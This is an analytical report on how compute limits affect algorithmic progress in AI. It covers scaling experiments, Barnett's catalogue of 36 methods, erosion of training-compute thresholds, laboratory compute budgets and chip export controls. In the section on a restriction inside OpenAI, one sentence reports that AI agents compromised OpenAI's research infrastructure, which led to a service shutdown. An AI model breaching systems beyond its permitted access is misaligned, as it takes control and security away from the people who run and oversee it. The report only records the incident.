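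Over eight years, a 21,400-fold gain is about 14.4 doublings, or one every 7 months. A 155-fold gain is about 7.3 doublings, or one every 13 months. Holding compute fixed therefore roughly halves the measured pace of progress. Almost all of the remaining progress comes from the switch to the transformer.

These totals are fragile because the largest runs used around 10^17 operations, and the estimates for 2023 extend the curves by about five orders of magnitude. The version of the paper that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, gave a total of 6,930 for 2012 to 2023, while the November revision gives 3,360. The revised total is roughly the product of 352 for the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, 3.7 for the Chinchilla rule and 2.6 for everything else. If the gap between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured,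 the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even when the curves match the experiments at 10^16 operations.

The contrast between large and small budgets remains after the revision. At 10^16 operations, the gain could be only a factor of about 20. Measured in orders of magnitude, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule also account for 88% of the progress in the main estimate, and for most of it in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried. If the remaining factor of 2.6 had been the only progress between 2017 and 2023, one doubling would have taken more than four years.

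The calculation behind the 155 figure assumes that researchers would have invented the transformer and everything else on the same dates and run the same number of experiments. It changes only the size of the models they trained. It therefore shows how much a cap on training runs would have reduced the benefit of known methods, but provides no evidence on whether researchers with fewer chips would have discovered less.

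The measured pace of algorithmic progress also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a bigger mixture-of-experts transformer every year. This design has many sub-networks, only a few of which run for each piece of text. The gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while the gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2, assuming that mixture-of-experts helps equally at every size. The comparison with LSTMs therefore shows rapid algorithmic progress even though the developer invents nothing new.

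The transformer has been public since 2017 and the Chinchilla rule since 2022. A cap on training runs would have greatly reduced measured progress in those years but left nearly as many unpublished ideas for a spy to steal. This weakens the argument about espionage, which assumes that slower progress means fewer secrets.

### Compute-dependent and compute-independent methods

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago (2025) asked whether language models could keep improving if computing power stopped growing. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, they sorted well-known methods into two classes. Compute-independent methods help about equally at every scale, while the benefit of compute-dependent methods depends on scale and may even turn into harm at small scale.

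They estimated most of the gains from figures in earlier publications. For the transformer, they used translation results. The best older model for English to French had needed 7.7 × 10^19 operations, and the base transformer matched it with 3.3 × 10^18, a gain of more than 20-fold. A comparison with a larger system gave a gain of about 50-fold.

| Method | What it changes | Class | Estimated gain |
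|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | the whole design | dependent | 20–50 |
| Mixture-of-experts | runs only part of the model at a time | dependent | 7–11 |
| Sparse attention | relates each word to only some earlier words | dependent | 4.8–7 |
| Multi-query attention | stores less data while generating text | dependent | 1 in training, up to 12 in use |
| FlashAttention | makes better use of the chip's memory | independent | 2–4 |
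| Rotary position embedding | encodes word order | independent | 1.7 |
| Layer normalisation | keeps values inside the model stable | independent | 1.7 |

Sanderson and colleagues then tested some of these methods on nanoGPT, a small open-source version of OpenAI's GPT-2, at about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of 3.48 in the smaller model and 1.80 in the larger one. A score below 1 means that a method made training less efficient. Multi-query attention scored 0.673 in the smaller model and 0.931 in the larger one, and sparse attention scored 0.515 and 0.964.

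Sanderson and colleagues read this as support for their two classes, because the dependent methods improved with size, but the support is weak. Neither dependent method did better than the baseline at either size, so the experiment never reached the scale at which they are supposed to help. The gain from the independent methods fell by almost half between the two sizes, which is odd for methods that should work equally well at any scale. The experiment also left out the two methods with the largest estimated gains, the transformer and mixture-of-experts.

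The first version of the study was even weaker because it reported results at one model size and had usable results for only one dependent method, multi-query attention. The June 2025 revision added the second size and sparse attention, which partly answers the complaint that the evidence on dependent methods came from a single test.

It does not answer another complaint, that pretraining loss is the wrong test for multi-query attention. Developers use that method to generate text faster, not to improve the loss. The estimate of 12 in the table comes from the method's original publication in 2019, which used a small model, so the benefit was already measurable at small scale. The benefit became more important later, when larger models began to run short of memory.

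### Finding a method and profiting from it

Researchers may need a large experiment to discover a method whose benefit doesn't show up in a small one. Scale can also matter after discovery, because a method found in a small experiment may become far more valuable when developers use it to train bigger models. These two effects are easy to confuse, but only the first would make a compute limit reduce the number of methods a laboratory finds.

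Henry Josephson, a member of the Chicago team, wrote in a guest post for Epoch AI that the largest advances "needed to have large amounts of compute to develop and validate". He attributed perhaps 99% of the total historical gain to compute-dependent methods.

The history of the transformer doesn't fit well with the claim that new methods need scale. By Sanderson and colleagues' figures, its inventors trained the base model with 3.3 × 10^18 operations and the big one with 2.3 × 10^19. A single modern AI chip could do either training run in about a day. Mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention also first appeared in small models. Sanderson and colleagues allow for this, since their definition concerns where a method's main benefits appear rather than where it was invented.

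These three cases are not typical, though. A twentyfold efficiency gain is easy to notice even in a small experiment, but a laboratory's many 1.2x improvements are harder to detect at that scale. Developers have also refined all three methods since, perhaps with much larger experiments. Barnett's catalogue of 36 methods is better evidence of how much compute developers needed.

Tom Davidson had argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few experiments are close to frontier scale. Josephson replied that the meaning of "small" has changed, since a leading laboratory may now use the word for an experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which few independent researchers could afford. He thinks such mid-sized experiments are enough to identify promising compute-dependent methods without constant full-scale runs. Here he concedes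 a good deal to Davidson. His answer suggests that a laboratory could lose much of its compute and still find important methods, as long as it could run mid-sized experiments.

Researchers can also train a new design at several small sizes and compare the slopes of the scaling curves, which may show that its advantage is growing long before it is large. Gundlach and colleagues needed only eight old chips to show that the transformer improves faster with scale than the LSTM, although they already knew which design would win.

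The Kaplan rule, which also came from fitting curves to training runs, shows how this can go wrong. Later researchers traced its errors partly to the small size of the models and partly to technical choices such as leaving some parameters out of the count. The mistake went uncorrected for two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, suggests that the error did little harm until training runs became very large, and that finding it required a series of expensive runs. A laboratory under a strict compute limit might have followed the wrong rule for much longer, although the error would also have done it less harm.

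Small runs can also make a method look useful when it doesn't help at scale. Forethought cites a study of data filtering, which means removing poor text from the training material. Filtering helped when compute was scarce, but its benefit shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. A laboratory limited to small experiments might collect methods like this and mistake them for progress.

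Larger experiments also make good ideas harder to miss. A new method usually has to beat an old one that engineers have spent years tuning, so a clumsy first attempt at a good idea may lose at small scale. If the method's advantage grows with scale, it can become large enough in a bigger experiment for the method to win anyway. Forethought gives the example of a badly built transformer in 2026, which might be only 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but would still be an obvious improvement.

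A compute limit probably slows discovery by making some methods hard to recognise and some rules hard to correct, but the experiments don't show by how much. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that compute limits would make better methods harder to discover and harder to use. The evidence that they would be harder to use is much stronger.

If a stolen method scales as the transformer does, a thief who trains with a hundredth of the owner's compute gets only about a sixth of the owner's gain. But if a country limits its compute and its rival does not, the rival could steal a method the country found in small experiments, use it in larger training runs, and gain more from it than the country does.

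*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes a thought experiment in which scale-dependence is more extreme. Better algorithms raise capabilities in proportion, but only up to a ceiling set by training compute. Further discoveries then have no effect until the laboratory gets more compute. In this scenario, a limit on training runs would leave a laboratory with methods it could not yet use, but they would still be worth stealing for anyone who expected to have more chips later. The paper says the evidence is conclusive that past progress favoured large scales, which seems too strong when the main estimate relies on such a long extrapolation.

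It is also uncertain whether limiting compute would slow future progress as much as it would have slowed past progress. Forethought points out that if new methods become available at each level of compute, there may be more or fewer of them within reach at today's scale than at 10^18 operations. Only two large scale-dependent changes are on record, too few to establish a trend. Commenting on the forum post *on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, one reader took the paper as evidence that progress from software alone would be slow. Another replied that nobody knows what would follow a third such change.

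### Mixture-of-experts

Gundlach and colleagues could not test mixture-of-experts properly in their small models, so they took a twofold gain from the literature and assumed it stays the same at every scale. Mixture-of-experts is one of the largest improvements they classify as scale-independent, but its gain probably depends on scale.

Forethought cites two studies in which the gain over an ordinary transformer keeps growing with compute. One estimates a gain of 7 at 10^22 operations, and the other a gain of 20 at 10^20. Although the estimates disagree, with the larger gain at the smaller scale, both are well above 2. Forethought says it is uncertain which growth rate is right.

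The comparison depends on how much text researchers use to train each kind of model. A comment under the same forum post cites experiments in which a model that used one eighth of its sub-networks at a time had a gain of about 3, and one that used one thirty-second had a gain of about 6. The first model needed three times as much text per active parameter to get its gain, and the second needed six times as much. A researcher who trains both designs on the same amount of text will therefore underestimate the advantage of mixture-of-experts.

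Sanderson and colleagues' higher estimate, 11, is less reliable than their estimate of 7. It comes from comparing the chip-hours needed to train DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which have similar ability but were trained on different chips and differed in many other ways. The estimate of 7 comes from a better-controlled comparison, in which both models used the same amount of arithmetic.

If mixture-of-experts belongs with the scale-dependent methods, the gain from scale-independent methods in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction falls from 2.6 to 1.3. Nearly all the progress they can explain would then depend on larger training runs. This makes a cap on the size of training runs look more effective at limiting what AI can do. It supports less strongly the idea that a limit leaves less to steal, because researchers found mixture-of-experts useful in small models before anyone built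 a very large one.

### Reinforcement learning, data and unpublished methods

All these experiments measure pretraining loss, but much of the recent improvement in AI has come from other sources, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which models work through step by step. Forethought thinks this training probably produced the largest leap in AI performance of the past few years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models improved performance about as much as using ten times the pretraining compute would, though such models cost more to run.

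Nobody has measured how that gain changes with scale. Forethought expects it to grow, because reinforcement learning needs some correct solutions to reward, and a very small model may produce none. Several studies also found that reinforcement learning levels off at a lower ability in small models than in large ones. Forethought calls this evidence suggestive and the question deeply uncertain.

A good experiment on whether reinforcement learning methods need scale would be difficult to design. Reinforcement learning comes at the end of training, so its results depend on every earlier choice of data and method. Its main value may be in helping models with problems unlike those they practised on, and Forethought knows of no agreed way to measure that. This lack of evidence makes it much harder to predict what a compute limit would do now. If the methods work equally well in small and large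 models, a laboratory under a limit could keep developing them with little compute, and they would be useful to a thief with few chips.

Both teams kept the training data fixed, so their experiments don't measure gains from better data. Pretraining loss is also a poor way to compare datasets, because each dataset has its own level of difficulty. The February forum post gives a rough idea of how much the experiments might miss. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. A recent program called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The post attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to engineering and 8 to better data. This split is a guess by someone who admits to having no experience training language models, but the fall in cost shows that people can make a small model much better without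 a large training run.

The experiments may also understate how well LSTMs can perform. Developers have spent years learning how to train transformers at large scale, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slopes. They could not search for such settings at every model size because the search becomes too expensive as models grow.

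Every method in these experiments is public, and Gundlach and colleagues include no innovations from after 2023. A foreign intelligence service would want to steal the methods that laboratories have found since then and kept secret. Those methods may depend on scale more than the published ones do, or less, and only the laboratories have the results that would show which.

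## Records of how much compute past innovations took

Research papers usually describe the experiments behind a new method in enough detail for a reader to estimate how much compute they took. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) makes these estimates for 36 methods used in two language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Its findings are the strongest direct evidence that a compute limit would not slow research much. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international ban on very large training runs together with restrictions on research.

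### How Barnett built the catalogue

Barnett chose these models because they were the best open models when they came out and their developers had described the training in detail. Both build on earlier models, so the search covered five models. A method counted only if the developers had used it or cited it as the inspiration for something they used. All 36 methods concern pretraining.

For each method, Barnett estimated the total number of operations in the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it. Barnett also estimated the hardware capacity, meaning how many operations per second the researchers' chips could perform.

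Barnett added up the compute for every model the transformer's inventors trained, including the altered versions that showed which parts of the design mattered, and got a total of 4 × 10^19 operations. The inventors used one machine with eight P100s, an older Nvidia chip. The machine could do about 85 trillion operations a second, so at full speed it could have finished the whole project in five and a half days.

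Barnett recorded that ZeRO, a method from 2019, took a negligible number of operations to develop but needed hardware capable of 50,000 trillion operations a second, about as much as 50 H100s. ZeRO divides the data that a training run keeps in memory among many chips, so that each chip no longer has to store a full copy. The arithmetic stays the same, so researchers can test the method by running a few steps on a large cluster, without training a whole model to check that the results are as good. Nine of the 36 methods took a negligible number of operations.

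| Method | Year | Operations | Capacity (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits words into pieces) | 2015 | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| ZeRO | 2019 | negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| Chinchilla rule | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | unknown |
| DeepSeekMoE (a form of mixture-of-experts) | 2024 | 1.19 × 10^23 | unknown |
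| Multi-token prediction (predicts several words ahead) | 2024 | 3.85 × 10^23 | unknown |

### Half the methods under a very low cap

Barnett estimated that a cap at the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, roughly 2 × 10^21 operations, would have ruled out only about half of these projects. A cap of eight H100s, the number in one standard server, would also have ruled out about half. Barnett thinks this overstates the effect of a cap, since researchers short of compute could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner or run their chips for longer.

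The projects have been getting bigger, though. Among those that used more than negligible compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware capacity grew about 2.1-fold. Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips can't explain all of this growth. If the trends continue to 2028, the median project will use 10^24 operations and about a thousand H100s. Barnett accepts that caps at those levels may slow progress.

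About three quarters of the methods from before 2023 fit under the GPT-2 cap, but none of the eight from 2024 do. Some of the 2024 figures are high because Meta and DeepSeek tested their own methods on large models, which smaller research groups rarely do. Even so, the overall figure of half is an average over a decade, and a cap that would have barely affected researchers in 2017 might affect today's researchers much more.

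The result for eight H100s is also less certain than it looks, because Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 methods. About 13 of those 23 fit under the cap. Of the 13 methods without figures, 12 used more operations than GPT-2's training, so they probably needed larger clusters than most. If none of the methods without figures would have fit, the share under the cap is little more than a third of all 36.

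However, the compute used in experiments has grown more slowly than the compute used to train the largest models. The latter has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so the typical project in Barnett's catalogue has shrunk by about half every year relative to those models. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers must test methods at nearly full scale, which Whitfill and Wu assume in finding that compute and labour are complements.

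### What the count leaves out

The catalogue contains only successes. Researchers rarely publish failed experiments, so Barnett describes the figures as a lower bound on the compute the researchers used. The compute they needed could have been lower than these figures, because a more careful team might have found the same method with less.

The missing compute could be very large. All 36 projects together used about 1.5 × 10^24 operations. That is 1.5% of a training run of 10^26 operations, and the largest runs have probably passed that size. By contrast, Denain and Wu's figures for Epoch AI imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on its other research compute in 2024 as on final training runs. Only part of that spending was on experiments, and OpenAI made neither of the two models. But if even a tenth of it paid for experiments, a leading laboratory uses far more compute to find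 its methods than the catalogue suggests.

Barnett also counts only the first paper on each method, but developers often want to see a method work in a larger model before they rely on it. The exception is fill-in-the-middle, which trains a model to complete a gap in a text. It appears twice because DeepSeek tested it again before using it. The original study took 6.6 × 10^22 operations and DeepSeek's test took 8.6 × 10^22. For the Chinchilla rule, the catalogue's figure is less than a fifth of the compute used to train the Chinchilla model, which did much to persuade other developers.

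Post-training methods, such as reinforcement learning, are missing too. Barnett suggests they may need smaller experiments, because developers had spent much less compute on post-training than on pretraining. Barnett also notes that this could change, and it since has.

It is also unclear whether researchers would have noticed all these methods without large models. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that training on human ratings and training models to reason might have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, even if someone had thought of them. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Researchers can publish such an idea after a small experiment, and someone else then has to run a large one to show that it doesn't work.

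Nine of the 36 methods are ways of spreading a training run over many chips. Researchers with eight chips each would have had little use for these methods, and so little reason to invent them. Their absence would matter mainly if the cap later ended or if someone would otherwise have stolen them to use on a larger cluster.

### One project and a laboratory's total

Barnett describes two kinds of policy. A government could give each company a budget of operations, for example 10^21 a month, or limit the chips each company may own. Both would restrict a company's total compute, but the calculation covers only whether each project would have fitted under the cap by itself. It doesn't measure how many projects a company could have carried out in a year, or how many failed attempts it would have had enough compute for.

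A laboratory that runs eight H100s all year at 40% of their peak speed gets about 10^23 operations. That is enough for 2,500 projects the size of the one that produced the transformer, or for a single project the size of the Chinchilla study, yet Barnett's analysis counts each as one method.

A cap on each project therefore blocks large projects but leaves the number of small ones unlimited. A limit on total compute allows a laboratory to run a large project if it gives up many small ones. How much a total limit slows discovery depends on how well researchers can guess which experiments will fail. Barnett's catalogue has no information on this because it doesn't include failures.

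The study is thus good evidence that a company under a strict cap on individual projects could still find many useful methods. It provides much less evidence about the effects of a limit on total compute, which the argument about espionage relies on. The figures for 1.5 × 10^24 operations are still a problem for that argument, because they suggest that researchers would have enough compute to repeat the successful experiments unless the total limit were very tight or the failures very numerous.

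### Cheap to find and expensive to use

Barnett gives every method the same weight, although some improved models far more than others. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the move from LSTMs to the transformer accounts for 72% of the progress they could explain, measured in orders of magnitude, and the Chinchilla rule accounts for about 16%. The cap would have allowed the transformer project, which used about a fiftieth of GPT-2's training compute, but blocked the Chinchilla study, which used about fifty times as much as GPT-2. By this measure, a cap that ruled out half the methods would still have let researchers discover the source of most of the explained progress.

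Gundlach and colleagues nevertheless conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress. They measure how much training compute a method saves at each scale, while Barnett measures how much compute it took to invent the method. Both can be right if a cap on training runs greatly reduces the gains from new methods but hardly reduces the number people find.

The main disagreement is about methods that look useless in small experiments, which researchers under a compute limit might miss. Barnett's catalogue can't rule this out. It shows the size of the experiments people ran, but those people also knew what large models could do and where they failed. Gaining that knowledge took a lot of compute, which the catalogue doesn't attribute to anyone.

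Judging by the catalogue, a moderate compute limit would probably not stop most discoveries. Its 2024 figures make it more plausible that a severe limit would slow them, because the methods that leading companies now adopt seem to come from much larger experiments than the transformer did.

### How fast methods improve

The usual figure for algorithmic progress is a factor of 3 a year. It comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered only pretraining and also produced the 22,000-fold estimate for 2012 to 2023. According to Epoch AI, the 95% interval for the yearly figure runs from 1.5 to 64 with updated data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, also from a 2024 study.

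Some later work gives similar or lower figures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the price of running models instead of the cost of training them, and finds that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It then restricts the data to open models, to remove the effect of competition on prices, and divides by the fall in hardware prices, which leaves a factor of about 3 a year for better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction gives a factor of about 2.1 a year. Ho's 2024 study also assumes, falsely, that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower.

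Other estimates are much higher. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many tests into one scale of ability, and it estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of about 6 a year. A cruder method, which looks for newer models that match an older one with less compute, gives a median factor of about 10 a year and a range from 2 to 400. The paper uses the cruder results only as a rough check.

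Aaron Scher of MIRI used a similar approach in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of ability, Scher found each model that reached it with less training compute than any before, and fitted a line to these models to estimate how quickly the minimum fell. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median line implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average of the lines implies about 60. The average is sensitive to extreme results, and one line implied a factor of 30,000, so 16 is the safer figure. Scher's overall guess was 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

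Outliers are a serious problem for this approach. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or more than 200 million, over a year. xAI had probably used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI, so the comparison is weak evidence of what researchers discovered in that month.

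### Catching up and moving the frontier

The high figures mostly measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls after someone first reaches it. Frontier progress is how quickly better methods raise the best ability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute.

Catching up is easier than getting there first for several reasons. A developer can train its model on the outputs of an existing one (distillation), and estimates of the new model's training compute normally leave out the compute used to train the existing one. The developer also knows that the goal is possible, and may know from publications or former employees which methods worked, whereas the first company also had to try the ones that failed. The first company may also have used far more compute than necessary, which makes later developers look efficient by comparison. Later developers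 can also aim their training at the tests that researchers use to measure ability, so their scores can overstate how far they have caught up.

Distillation helps much less at the frontier, because nobody has a better model to copy. Epoch AI gives the example of a developer whose largest model used 10^25 operations. Distillation can reproduce that model's abilities with less compute, but it can't give the developer a better model for the same 10^25 operations.

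Epoch AI found, using its index of model abilities, that the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed models by only about four months on average since January 2026.

A catch-up rate of 16 or 60 a year includes copying, so leading laboratories are not necessarily making new discoveries at that pace. The stock of unpublished methods that spies could steal from them grows with frontier progress, which is probably slower. High catch-up rates may partly reflect how quickly knowledge already leaves the laboratories, legally and illegally.

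### Why a fixed threshold wears out

Many proposals would forbid training runs above a fixed number of operations. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains how better methods undermine such a rule. In the system it considers, inspectors monitor every large cluster of AI chips but not small ones. As training becomes more efficient, a developer on a monitored cluster can eventually build a dangerous model without crossing the threshold, so governments have to lower it. Later, someone can build such a model on a small cluster. If a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough, controlling AI through chips would probably become impossible.

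How long this takes depends on the gap between the threshold and the compute an ability needs today:

years until the threshold fails = log(compute needed today ÷ threshold) ÷ log(yearly improvement factor)

Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 for the yearly factor. MIRI has proposed a threshold of 10^24 operations, and eight H100s can do about 10^23 in a year. For an ability that now takes 10^26 operations, the formula gives:

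| Yearly improvement | Years until 10^24 is enough | Years until 10^23 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 times | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The faster rows apply best to abilities that some model already has, because a developer can use that model as a teacher to reproduce them. If governments stopped all larger training runs before anyone had built a dangerous model, there would be no such teacher, and frontier progress would be the better guide. A threshold is therefore likely to hold for longer if governments impose it before the dangerous ability exists.

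Forethought gives another reason to expect slower erosion. Scale-dependent methods stop gaining value once a cap fixes the size of training runs. MIRI's proposal assumed a threefold improvement each year. At Forethought's pace for fixed compute, one doubling every 13 months, the 4.2 years in the table become about seven. That would weaken the case for banning research in addition to capping compute. But Forethought's estimate leaves out most gains from better data and reinforcement learning, so the real pace could be faster.

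A cap on training runs does little to stop the research that makes the cap less effective over time. All 36 projects in Barnett's catalogue used less than 10^24 operations in total, so MIRI's threshold would not have blocked any of them. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett concludes that governments would probably have to restrict some research directly to hold AI back for more than a few months. Countries would find it hard to verify each other's compliance with such restrictions, and much harder once AI systems can do the research themselves.

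## What laboratories with much and little compute have achieved

A laboratory's spending on compute includes the failed experiments that published papers leave out. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly three quarters of it on research. It based this on press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors that September. According to those reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on answering customers' queries, and $1 billion on research. OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years, which Epoch AI guessed meant two, so it doubled the figure to $2 billion. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, so Epoch AI added the two to get the $5 billion of research compute that Denain and Wu also use.

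### How companies divide their compute

Denain and Wu's estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute depends heavily on the cost of one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for three to five and a half months, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $400 million, most of the total for all final runs. At the top of every range, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, nearly a quarter of OpenAI's spending on research compute, and most of that spending would still have gone to other research.

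| Company and period | Research compute | Share of it for final runs | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $1.8 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | unknown | $2.7 billion |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | unknown |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | unknown |

The figures for Anthropic are rougher. Epoch AI took them from a press report on Anthropic's optimistic projections, and inferred the cost of serving customers from the company's revenue and profit margin.

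Customers seem to be using a growing share of OpenAI's compute. The company's projected spending on research compute for 2025 was about $9 billion. For 2026 it has committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple the 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 total of about $17 billion, with a little over half going to research. The research and total figures come from different sources and may not be comparable. If they are, OpenAI now has more compute outside research that it could give up, so a limit on its total compute would have to be tighter than in 2024 to affect its experiments.

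A limit on a whole country's compute would leave a leading laboratory even more room to grow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Under a national limit, a leading laboratory could keep growing for some time by outbidding other users for chips.

Outsiders have had to reconstruct all this from leaks and stock-market filings. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to see how laboratories allocate compute. A government that wanted to cap the share used for research would need these figures and a way to check them.

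The two Chinese companies both spent most of their research compute on something other than final runs, although they could learn from the leaders' publications and products. One would expect a company behind the leaders to spend less on experiments and more on final runs, because it can see which ideas worked. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu also found that the share of MiniMax's research compute spent on final runs falls to 12.2% without its video model, Hailuo. This figure is slightly too low, because they couldn't remove Hailuo's experiments from the total.

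### What holds the leading companies back

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI called compute a "gating factor" for progress and expected it to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. The company ran more experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. Coding agents became much more common over that period, but the company also gained much more compute, so the count can't show which was responsible.

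Laboratories now use compute for research labour as well as experiments. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. By October the figure was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a summary of a second OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, or $1,400 per working day.

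Agents probably still take only a small part of OpenAI's compute. A hypothetical research staff of a thousand, each using $2,400 of AI a day for 250 days, would use $600 million a year, just over 1% of the $50 billion budget. The $2,400 is an average raised by heavy users, and it is based on list prices, which exceed what the computing costs OpenAI. But at the pace Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, six more doublings would bring the $600 million to $38 billion. Before then, either the growth has to slow or the agents will compete with experiments for chips. A company that lost some of its compute today could easily keep its agents running, but in a year or two it might not be able to.

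How much labour the agents replace depends on the work. In October they completed an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so choosing more suitable tasks may explain part of the gain. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team in exchange for three months' access to frontier agents. Researchers who spoke to the company still complained about the agents' judgement. When they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, they credited people, but they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex,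 had helped to produce key insights for the model's successor.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI assistance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause. However, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. If Anthropic increased researcher productivity and experiment compute in the same proportion, AI accounts for only 55% of their joint effect under a Cobb-Douglas function with weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. This lowers AI's share of the speed-up from 80% to about 44%.

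Tadepalli takes this as a reason to restrict research compute. The argument holds only if Anthropic added compute that fast, which Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives. Chips are expensive and Anthropic's customers want them too, so the increase may have been smaller. Even so, some of what looks like a gain from AI labour would not have happened without more experiments, and a limit on compute could have prevented that part of the gain.

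Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI had automated some parts of the work. AI wrote most of the company's production code, and the Argon model still scored above Google's usual trend. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that Google credited the score to more compute and organisational investment. This is what one would expect if compute now limited progress more than writing code did. In November 2026, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in Google's recent gains.

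### A restriction inside OpenAI

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down a service that it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with much tighter restrictions, and the compute going to reinforcement learning fell sharply while researchers adapted. On August 7, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and allowed researchers to run it only in more secure environments.

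In the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the combined total, which fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI concluded that when a new rule frees compute from one use, the compute will go to others. One week at one company is weak evidence, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in how governments regulate compute. But a cap on only the largest training runs would probably also shift compute to other uses, and the laboratory would keep accumulating secrets. The quick switch also suggests that OpenAI's researchers already had experiments they lacked the chips to run, though some of these may not have been very useful.

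### Chip controls as a natural experiment

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Such an event is a natural experiment if it changes conditions for one group but not for a similar one. If the two countries' laboratories differed only in their chips, comparing their progress would show how much it depends on compute.

The restriction was mild at first. Nvidia designed the H800 chip for the Chinese market, with the same peak speed as the H100. But Denain and Wu note that it had worse memory and slower links to other chips. The US government banned the H800 too in October 2023 and has changed the rules several times since.

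Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. The gap between individual companies can be wider. In 2025, Anthropic spent about 19 times as much on research compute as Z.ai and 29 times as much as MiniMax, though Z.ai's figure omits hardware it owns, and China's largest technology companies have far more compute than either. Yet the best models with downloadable weights, which are mostly Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by only about four months in 2026.

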